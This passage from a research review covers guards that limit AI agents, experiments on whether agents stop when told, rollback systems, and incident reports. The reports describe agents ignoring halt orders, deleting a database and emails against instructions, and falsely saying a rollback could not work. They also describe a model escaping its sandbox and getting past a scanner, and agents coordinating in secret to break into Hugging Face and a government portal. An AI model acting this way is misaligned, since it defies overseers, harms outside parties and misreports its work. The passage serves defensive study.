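Other systems tested on the same benchmark give a partial check on these results. FORGE also raised average success on the airline tasks, though not with every model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard with rules written in Lean. At least 33 forbidden calls changed data with the guard off, and none did with it on. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The change for individual models ranged from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5. So all three systems reliably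 block what their rules forbid, but the gain in completed tasks seems to depend on the model and on how often the tasks lead it to attempt a forbidden action.

### Blocking or steering

After a check refuses an action, the harness can end the run, return a bare refusal, or explain the problem and suggest a permitted alternative. Check Point, which sells security products, promotes suggesting an alternative, which it calls "agentic steering". The Finnish trade publication ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking outright, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection.

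The report gives no figures, and the experiments took place in a research environment, not with a commercial product. Since Check Point has an interest in the result, the report is weak evidence by itself. The company would still stop an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker had taken it over. It would steer an agent that pursues its task too eagerly and tries to use a tool or file it shouldn't, which it considers the more common case. It also warns that people start to bypass security measures that interrupt their work too often.

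Outside research mostly agrees with Check Point. *LEANGUARD* has the most direct comparison, because the same rules blocked the same kinds of call with and without an explanation. Task success was 68.9% with a bare refusal and 70.9% with feedback, so the explanation recovered about half of the 3.8 points lost with bare refusals. *ToolSafe* (2026) also reports that ending the run whenever a guard detects an attack noticeably reduces task completion, while feedback lets the agent continue with the user's task.

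*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the state of the agent and its harness in database tables, tracks how data flows between the records, and answers each violation with advice that fits the policy and the situation. The paper reports that no attacks succeeded on AgentDyn and that the agent completed more tasks than it did without any defence. ActGov, by contrast, lost up to 17 points on this benchmark, so an outside test of the *Environment Steering* system would be particularly useful.

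Steering an agent with a refusal works only if the refusal was correct. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked what agents did after being blocked by AttriGuard, a defence that judges a tool call by what influenced it. AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2. In 13 runs it blocked an unauthorised action, and in 12 of these the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine actions that the user had authorised, and the agent didn't recover in any of those runs. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a wrong refusal may block the only legitimate way to do the task, while a correct one leaves it available. If the check wrongly rejects a valid invoice, the invoice agent has no other proper way to pay it and should ask the finance office.

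### What stricter checks cost

Changing only a guard's strictness shows the trade-off between protection and completed work most clearly. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a trained guard that rates how serious a suspected violation is. When the untuned guard blocked only at level 4, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and 3.6% of harmless runs were wrongly blocked. When it blocked from level 2 upwards, those rates were 3.2% and 14.6%. After ten rounds of further training, the rates at the stricter setting were 2.8% and 12.5%. The training slightly reduced both kinds of error at that setting, but the operator still had to choose between them.

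False blocks also do more damage than one would expect from their frequency. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against people who try to talk them into harmful actions, compared two guards. The more lenient guard blocked something in 2.6% of harmless conversations and never refused an authorised action without later approving it. The stricter guard blocked something in 24.7%. In 101 harmless conversations, it refused an authorised action and never later approved it, and 100 of those conversations ended in failure.

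Fixed rules don't guarantee a good tradeoff between security and usefulness either. In *CT0* (2026), a guard that matched fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks on AgentDojo tasks, but the agent completed only 18 of those tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. A guard based on a language model let two attacks through and made the agent fail only one of the 23 tasks it had completed without an attack.

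*AIRGuard* (2026) tested the same policy as a prompt and as a rule enforced by a separate program while the agent ran. The prompt lowered attack success from 22% to 17% and left the utility score unchanged at 86%. With enforcement, attack success fell to 4% and the utility score fell to 75%.

### Who writes the rules

All these results depend on good rules, and who wrote the rules differs a lot between experiments. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand from the airline's policy, which is the closest these studies come to using an existing company policy, although the company is simulated. Such a policy describes what the business wants, and an expert can turn it into code. But the baggage gate shows how badly this can go even when specialists work from a clear written document.

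For ActGov's main results, GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues then tried five rounds with less training material and no human review. The agent, which always ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks with rules written by the same model, compared with 60.0% in the main experiment. It completed about 30% with rules written by either Qwen3.6-flash or MiniMax-M2.5. The attack success rate never exceeded 0.7%. In this test, a poor rule writer therefore mostly made the envelope too strict, which is safer than making it too loose. But a company would probably respond to an agent that refuses most of its work by quickly loosening the rules.

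*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system in which a language model judges an agent's system calls as they occur, so nobody has to list every case beforehand. The agent completed 72.9% of software tasks with the check and 71.5% without it, so the check did not measurably reduce task completion. However, 36 of 340 attacks succeeded. Most of these succeeded only partly, for example by reading a sensitive file without misusing it, and the model was more likely to accept such a step if the material it received included a reason for it. A fixed rule protecting the file would apply regardless of the reason, but someone would have to identify the file beforehand.

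Who writes the gates also affects how far to trust a test. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy but evaluated them on the tasks they had been working with. When they repeated the evaluation, they changed the random seeds but kept the same tasks. They note that testing frozen gates on new tasks would be cleaner. The finance office that uses the invoice agent would face a harder problem, because it would have to write its rules before seeing next year's invoices and would have no benchmark to supply the right answers.

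### When the tasks, the attacker or the policy change

To measure the effect of new tasks, Zhang and colleagues applied the rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn. The agent completed 10.0% of tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules developed for AgentDyn. When they applied AgentDyn's rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attacks succeeded in either case, because the rules blocked nearly everything unfamiliar. Even the main results may overstate ActGov's performance somewhat, because the same task could appear in both training and testing, paired with different attacks.

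The gain also depends on which tasks are tested. On eight airline tasks chosen because they invite forbidden actions, Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30.0 points, more than twice the gain on all 50. A company whose customers rarely ask for forbidden changes should expect a smaller gain than either.

A fixed collection of attacks also can't reproduce the way attackers change their methods once they meet a defence. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) warns that such collections give "a false sense of security", and NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the share of runs in which an attack compromised a web agent protected by the SnapGuard defence rose from 15.9% to 80.6% when the attack adapted. *AI Agents May Always Fall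 for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a rise from under 1% to 96.7% for an email assistant. Neither experiment tested an action envelope, but both show that a system can resist most fixed attacks and still be compromised by most adaptive ones.

Envelopes based on where information came from seem to resist reworded attacks better than defences that judge the agent's behaviour. *ROPE* (2026) describes one such envelope and tests it on AgentDyn against a program that keeps rewording the injected instruction to get past the defence. The rewording had almost no effect on ROPE, and another origin-based system was also fairly resistant. Behaviour-based defences did worse. This is plausible because an attacker can easily reword an instruction but can't easily change the fact that it arrived in an untrusted email. ROPE's developers ran the test themselves and used only one method of adapting attacks,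 so other methods might still work.

Rules about origin can also block legitimate actions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* argues that strict isolation makes an agent ignore legitimate approvals. If the warehouse manager confirms by email that the goods have arrived, an invoice agent that never acts on emails will leave the invoice unpaid until someone records the delivery elsewhere.

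Attackers can also try more than once, so NIST recommends testing repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the highest rate measured for ActGov, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%. The real figure could be lower, because a fixed rule that blocks an attack once will usually block an identical one again, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

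Finally, the policy can change after the test. ActGov's rules were frozen during its evaluation, and the airline's policy stayed the same throughout Reddy and colleagues' experiments. If a real airline extended its free cancellation window from 24 hours to 48, its cancellation gate would block valid requests until someone updated the code. If the airline tightened the rule instead, the old gate would allow forbidden cancellations without showing an error.

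## Controlled experiments on stopping an agent

When an attack gets past the envelope, someone has to stop the agent, and a stop can fail at several points. The agent may not notice the order, or may notice it and continue its task. The harness can prevent the agent from continuing, whatever the model writes, but a payment may still be left half made. Several experiments have measured whether agents notice and obey stop requests, but few have measured what a stopped agent leaves unfinished.

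### A halt in the middle of a health check

Munirathinam's *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* describes four experiments that test the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server uses to ask an agent to withdraw. Like robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away, it works only if the visitor cooperates. One form of the signal, the halt, asks an agent that is already working to stop. Under the specification, the agent should not continue just because its task is unfinished. It should take only the smallest step that leaves a safe state, then report what it did.

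In the main halt experiment, the agent had to check a server's health over a remote connection. It chose its own commands, usually about four, to report disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs, and then wrote a summary. The harness delivered the halt after the first or second command. In 20 runs the halt appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it, and in another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. The 20 control runs received no halt, and all finished the check. Half the runs in each group used GPT-4o and half used GPT-4o mini, both OpenAI models from 2024.

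None of the 40 agents that received a halt stopped. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the check. Munirathinam later repeated the tool-output version with GPT-4o mini and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model | Where the halt appeared | Runs that stopped | Runs that mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
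| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat | Tool output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tool output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Moving the halt into the conversation made the agents running on the two OpenAI models notice it, but they tended to finish the check anyway and then mention that someone had asked them to stop. Gemini mostly noticed the halt even in tool output, and stopped 80% of the time. With only 20 runs, its true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

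Under the strict measure of stopping, an agent that runs two harmless commands to wrap up counts the same as one that ignores the halt completely. A few extra commands hardly matter in a health check, but two or three further actions by the invoice agent could be payments of up to 5,000 euros each.

### Asking an agent not to start

Agents were more cooperative when they were told at the start to stay out. Munirathinam gave them a simpler task, checking free disk space, and showed them a login notice prohibiting automated access. In a small first test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini withdrew in all five runs each, and the coding agent Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs. When the prompt added that the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o mini and Claude Code still withdrew. Going ahead was arguably right if the owner had authorised the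 check, but GPT-4o could not verify that.

A larger test gave each model 20 runs. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Meta's Llama 3.3 registered the notice in only three runs and never withdrew. The test also used two milder notices, one asking agents to work slowly and the other only warning them. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs where it saw one of these, so the agents weren't treating every official-looking notice as an order to leave. But the request to work slowly had no measurable effect, and no agent passed the warning on to its operator.

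Compliance at login did not reliably predict compliance later. GPT-4o mini always stayed out when asked at login but never stopped once it had started. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least compliant of the four main models at login, yet it usually stopped when asked in the middle of a task. A company that wants to know whether its agent will stop therefore has to test it while it is working.

### Taking the decision away from the model

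The last experiment added an interceptor to the harness, a program that reads every tool result before the model does and ends the agent's loop as soon as it finds the halt. It stopped all 120 runs across six models from four companies, with no further tool calls. In another 120 runs of the same simulated task, where the models decided whether to stop, 28 agents (23%) stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of these, and the other five models stopped in 8 of 100 runs. Agents in this second set of runs carried out 195 actions after the halt.

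The perfect score shows that the interceptor worked with six models' ways of making tool calls, including several calls at once. It also raised no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt. The score is not evidence about the models themselves, because they could not affect whether the loop ended. The interceptor stops only the loop it monitors. Like any stop order, the halt needs authentication, because a malicious server could send the same text.

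These experiments are a pilot, which Munirathinam ran alone. Most tests had no more than 20 runs for each combination of model and condition, and the tasks were short and harmless. A longer task might make agents more likely to try to finish, and a riskier one might make them more careful. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, although the enforcement test included the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

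### Newer models and signed requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Their method works on recordings:

1. They record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the recording at some point and insert a request to stop.
3. The model under test reads everything up to that point and writes the next response. It can stop, postpone, refuse, carry on with the task, or ask the harness to check the request's digital signature.
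4. If it asks for the check, the harness reports whether the request came from the trusted operator, and the model responds again.

The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). The seven models produced 63,000 responses, covering 50 tasks from each source, ten positions per task and six wordings of the request.

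The models usually agreed to stop, failing to comply in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had failure rates of 0.3% or less on all three. These rates look much better than GPT-4o's, and newer models probably do obey more often, but the two studies differ in tasks, wording and scoring.

Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the stop request arrived as unsigned plain text. In another test, they hid a stop request in a file or query result, a form of prompt injection that the agent should ignore.

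| Model | SWE-bench: failed to stop, with signature check | Same, without | Terminal-Bench: failed to stop, with signature check | Same, without | Hidden requests wrongly obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
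| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests are unsigned, agents that obey genuine ones also tend to be fooled by hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly every genuine request on Terminal-Bench and for most hidden ones too. Fable 5 ignored almost all the hidden requests, but also 23% of the genuine ones. It seems unfair to count all of that 23% as resistance, because an agent that can't tell who is speaking has to guess.

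The signature check coincided with large improvements for most models, but it may not have been the only cause, because the same setup also identified the trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action. On Terminal-Bench, many of the noncompliant responses, mostly from Qwen, called the request suspicious, and few of those agents ran the check. Others ran it, learned that the request was genuine and still continued. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check.

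The agents' stated reasons suggest that they fail to stop partly because they prioritize finishing the task. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the collection, the agent explicitly put the task first. A warning that the token budget was nearly exhausted, followed by an order to stop, sometimes prompted the agent to keep working. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Compliance also varied with the wording of the request. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of requests that simply said to stop, compared with 6.1% of all requests.

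In the runs without signatures, 77% of the agents that failed to comply kept working without refusing or postponing. An operator who looks only for explicit refusals would miss these failures. Checking for tool calls after the order to stop is more reliable.

The harness blocked every command that a model proposed after the request, so the study measures only what the models said they would do. A model that agrees to stop counts as compliant even though no process ended, and one that proposes another command might have stopped a moment later. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Judge models put the average probability that a transcript came from an evaluation at 95% or more for the two benchmarks and 79% for SWE-chat.

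Perez's survey of laboratory studies reports that some models resisted being shut down, even when told to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the most comprehensive of these studies and argues that most of the study's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The *ShutdownMod* results fit that reading fairly well, though they don't cover agents that try to prevent a stop request.

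### Stopping without an order

Ideally an agent would also stop by itself when it no longer has a basis for continuing. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests this with multi-stage analytical tasks, some of which the agent should abandon because an earlier stage has failed. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, stopped correctly in 23% of those cases. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, it stopped correctly in 79%, but its accuracy at continuing when it should fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23% despite the new instructions, and only one of 13 agents got above 50%.

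So an instruction can make some agents more likely to stop, but they will also stop unnecessarily more often. A precondition in the invoice agent's envelope is a better safeguard wherever someone can write one.

### A stopped agent with a running command

Even if the harness enforces the stop, an action can continue outside the agent's loop. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, tested a harness he had built by interrupting it from the keyboard during a 30-second command. In all three runs, the harness immediately reported that the command had aborted before completion, but the command kept running and finished its work. About 30 seconds later, the harness exited with a success code.

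The agent in this test couldn't start anything new, so it had stopped by the measure used in Munirathinam's experiments. But the record was false, and that could do more damage than the delay. If the command had been sending a batch of payments, the finance office would have read that the batch was aborted and might have sent it again. Three runs of one harness can't establish how common the fault is, but they show that a test that counts only new tool calls can't detect it.

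Joshi lists related faults that a test should look for. A click on "allow" may arrive after the stop and still run the action, or the harness may report to the model that a person refused an action when the stop had cancelled the approval request. To fix the first fault, the harness should check for a stop before every tool call, because checking only once per step can let a call run after the stop. To fix the second, it should use separate messages for an action that a person refused, one that never started and one that didn't finish.

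### Going back to an earlier state

A stop that leaves files half changed is less of a problem if the harness can restore them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness layer that keeps an agent's work provisional until the whole task has passed a check. File changes go into a separate copy, and messages or calls to outside services wait in an outbox. If the task passes, the layer makes the changes permanent and releases everything in the outbox, and if it fails, the layer discards both.

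In five scripted runs, Cordon rolled back a bad step the agent had taken. The rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume afterwards. Rollback is fast because Cordon only has to discard a copy. Cordon does the extra work earlier, when it copies the working folder before running a command, and copying takes longer for large folders. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report that tasks took about 25% to 28% less time with Cordon than without it, excluding time spent waiting for approvals. This is surprising because Cordon adds work to each step, and someone else should repeat the measurement.

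Cordon can't recall a message once it has left the outbox. It can only record what happened so that someone can compensate for it. If the harness crashes while a command is running, Cordon may also be unable to determine how far the command got, and a person then has to resolve the case. The invoice agent's fifth payment raised the same problem, and the fast rollback doesn't solve it.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort actions by what the harness can still do about them:

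| Kind of action | Example | When it takes effect | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Change to a local file | When the task succeeds | The harness discards it |
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | At once | The harness cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | When the task succeeds | The harness never sends it |

One experiment tested recovery by making tool calls fail at random while GPT-4.1 worked through simulated shop tasks. Some calls failed before they had any effect, while others took effect but returned no answer, as when a stop arrives between a payment and the bank's confirmation. A task counted as a success only if the final state contained no leftovers, duplicates or unfinished compensation. This is one of the few experiments to measure something close to a safe state, although the interruptions were faults, not stop orders.

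When each call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work succeeded in 16 of 30, effectively a tie. The six other methods, including one that used saga-style compensation, completed between 0% and 7% of tasks cleanly. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a 30% failure rate is far higher than most real systems would see and Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods.

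Atomix did have an advantage over checkpoints with actions that nobody can undo. In a separate test, it held back all 500 emails that should not go out and released all 500 that should. This works only if a developer has correctly labelled the email tool as irreversible; otherwise, the email leaves at once. The added computation takes only microseconds per call, but as in GitHub's design, the agent has to continue without knowing the outcome. The invoice agent could queue ten transfers this way, and a halt before the release would cancel all of them. Once the release begins, some transfers may go out while others fail. Atomix can't repair such a partial failure, so it reports it to the operator.

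Common agent software offers less than either prototype. *ACRFence* (2026) surveys 12 agent frameworks and finds none that guarantees each tool call takes effect exactly once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests of five frameworks in which rollback led to double payments and other failures. It compares several newer recovery systems and concludes that all still depend on the outside service for effects already released, such as payments.

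Some researchers also restore what the agent remembers. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent's context and environment to the same checkpoint, but keeps notes on the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. Of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 include any form of rollback, and fewer still try to undo effects on outside systems.

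### Testing what a halt leaves behind

To test a safe halt directly, researchers would stop an agent at many moments and compare its records with the outside world. For the invoice agent, this means checking the ledger against the bank statement after each stop and counting the payments that appear in only one of them. None of the experiments above does this with a live model and a stop order.

Joshi comes closest to testing the record itself. His tests kill the harness before, during and after a scripted tool call, restart it and inspect the log. The log stayed readable, and every call had either its real result or a note that the outcome was unknown and needed checking before anyone repeated the call. However, after a crash, calls that had never started had the same note. A person taking over from the invoice agent would then have to look up payments that the agent never sent, which takes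 time but is much safer than having a log that lists them as paid.

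## Incident reports where limits or stops failed

In an experiment, whoever stops the agent knows which agent it is and has a stop ready, but this isn't always true in real incidents. One owner was away from the computer that ran her agent, and one company had to stop agents without knowing who owned them. Judging from reports, such incidents have three causes: nobody had set a limit, a person had stated a limit but no program enforced it, or a program enforced a limit but it was wrong for the situation or the agent got past it.

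### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The agent could change both his application and the live database behind it. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

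No alarm seems to have gone off. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. By then the deletion had finished and could no longer be stopped.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not work, but it did, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Since a model can describe the damage confidently and be wrong, the record of a halt has to come from the harness or the database.

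Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but an explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence about the cause. The agent's permissions are better evidence, because it could delete the live database only if it had access to it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code. According to Tom's Hardware, a code freeze should also hold from then on. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

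These fixes suggest that the freeze had been only an instruction to the model. The system lacked a check that blocked every write to the live database during the freeze. Such a check is simple to build because it doesn't have to judge whether a particular change is a good idea.

### An email agent that kept deleting

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. In her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent was still able to delete mail without her approval. This setup had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier parts of a session to fit the model's input. Her instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting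 emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of them.

Yue noticed this herself and tried to stop the agent from her phone. Her screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped it there. Afterwards she had to sort out which emails belonged back in her inbox. Most mail services keep deleted messages for a while, so much of the damage was probably reversible.

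OpenClaw may have had a working stop command. PC Gamer cites a reply to Yue claiming that the word "stop", sent alone, aborts whatever the agent is doing. Her three urgent orders all contained other words, so if the claim is right, the harness passed them to the model as ordinary text. If an alignment researcher can't find the stop command in an emergency, it needs a better design, such as a visible button that blocks all tool calls.

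PC Gamer also says the story may not be real, and the only evidence comes from Yue. But the story is consistent with the experiments that put halt instructions in the conversation, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mentioned the instructions but didn't follow them.

The harness should have stored the approval rule outside the conversation, where compaction couldn't remove it, and let Yue stop the agent from her phone. A cap on deletions, such as twenty an hour, would also have limited the loss while she ran to stop it. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox. The test inbox was very unlikely to reveal the fault, because a small inbox doesn't trigger compaction.

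### A model that spent an hour getting out

In both of those cases the agent met no technical barrier, but there was one in an incident described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and a few staff were using it under monitoring. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, and the model's sandbox blocked outside access. But the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub.

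The model followed the contest's instructions. It searched for about an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and published its submission. OpenAI noticed and quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. One of those came from Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company had entered in the contest. The leaked method was harmless, but if the model had leaked customer data, nobody could have recalled that either.

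In a second case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model found a way past it and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concludes that approving actions one at a time isn't enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it further, and added a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether it continues. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one, the model tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to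 end on its machine, but the command timed out. Both were minor partly because the attempts failed. The replays are modest evidence for the monitor, since OpenAI ran them itself and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing again.

Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they ran into the sandbox, so the sandbox seemed stronger than it was until a more persistent model exposed the weakness. A company that changes its agent's model should retest the agent's limits, even if the limits haven't changed.

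### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but could install software from an internal package server. OpenAI meant them to work separately. It had switched off safeguards that its products use, to measure the models' maximum capabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The monitors that read a model's written reasoning weren't running on these tests either.

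The agents began leaving notes for each other on the package server. At first, the shared credentials OpenAI had given them allowed this. Later they exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, where they looked for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Perez, citing an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack.

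Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated system in which a language model sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. Staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. On 16 July they still didn't know which model had driven the attack, but they could stop it because everything they had to change was on their own systems. The agents kept running at OpenAI, however, and turned to its internal network. They read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

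OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
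| 4 and 5 July | The package server failed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator access | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the running tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Blocked the test entirely and cut network access |

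The stop in early July failed at the last step of a safe halt, setting the conditions for restart. OpenAI repaired the server, but the agents that had broken it went back to the same tests with the same model. By 8 July they had rebuilt their message board and regained internet access.

OpenAI staff learned what had happened almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation, and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

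Stopping everything then took nine more days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July they reported that all work with this family of models had stopped. On 29 July they found another saved version of the model still running and shut that down too. Stopping agents quickly therefore also requires an up-to-date list of every running copy.

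On 19 July, in a separate test, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. If a halt ends every process but leaves such material in place, the next agent may continue from where the last one stopped.

The tests also gave the agents no good way to give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A rule ending each run after a fixed amount of effort without progress might have prevented much of the activity. Some agents declined to take part once they saw what the others were doing. Another hesitated because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". The harness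 has to check that each approval comes from someone entitled to give it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also reports that, in a test it built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI obtained them itself and with hindsight. An earlier alert wouldn't necessarily have led to a stop, since on 27 June the responders traced an alert to the right test and let the test continue.

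A new rule addresses that weakness more directly. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the fail-closed principle to human responders. If the rule had been in force on 27 June and the alert had been rated that severe, the responders would have had to pause the test, because the activity they found was real.

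Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. Its staff wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. The models' safeguards worked as designed, but they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open model on their own machines instead.

### The Medicare portal and the 84 days

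The next incident happened before the Hugging Face break-in but came to light after it. In June 2026, as part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI's research team asked an agent to research public medical spending. The agent visited a portal where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's health insurance programme, and the portal blocked some of its requests. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got past these restrictions on 18 June, opened both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. The government doesn't believe the agent reached personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

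Nobody seems to have stopped the agent. The government's systems didn't detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later, while looking into unwanted behaviour by its models. It notified Services Australia another 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The agency informed Australia's cyber-security service on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal further delays in Canberra.

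The breach went undetected for the first 54 days. The next 30 days of delay are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about it. Such a delay also makes the repair harder. An executive at the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that companies often keep access logs for 90 days. An organisation that learns of a breach after 84 days then has six days to save the first records. The article describes similar cases, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days.

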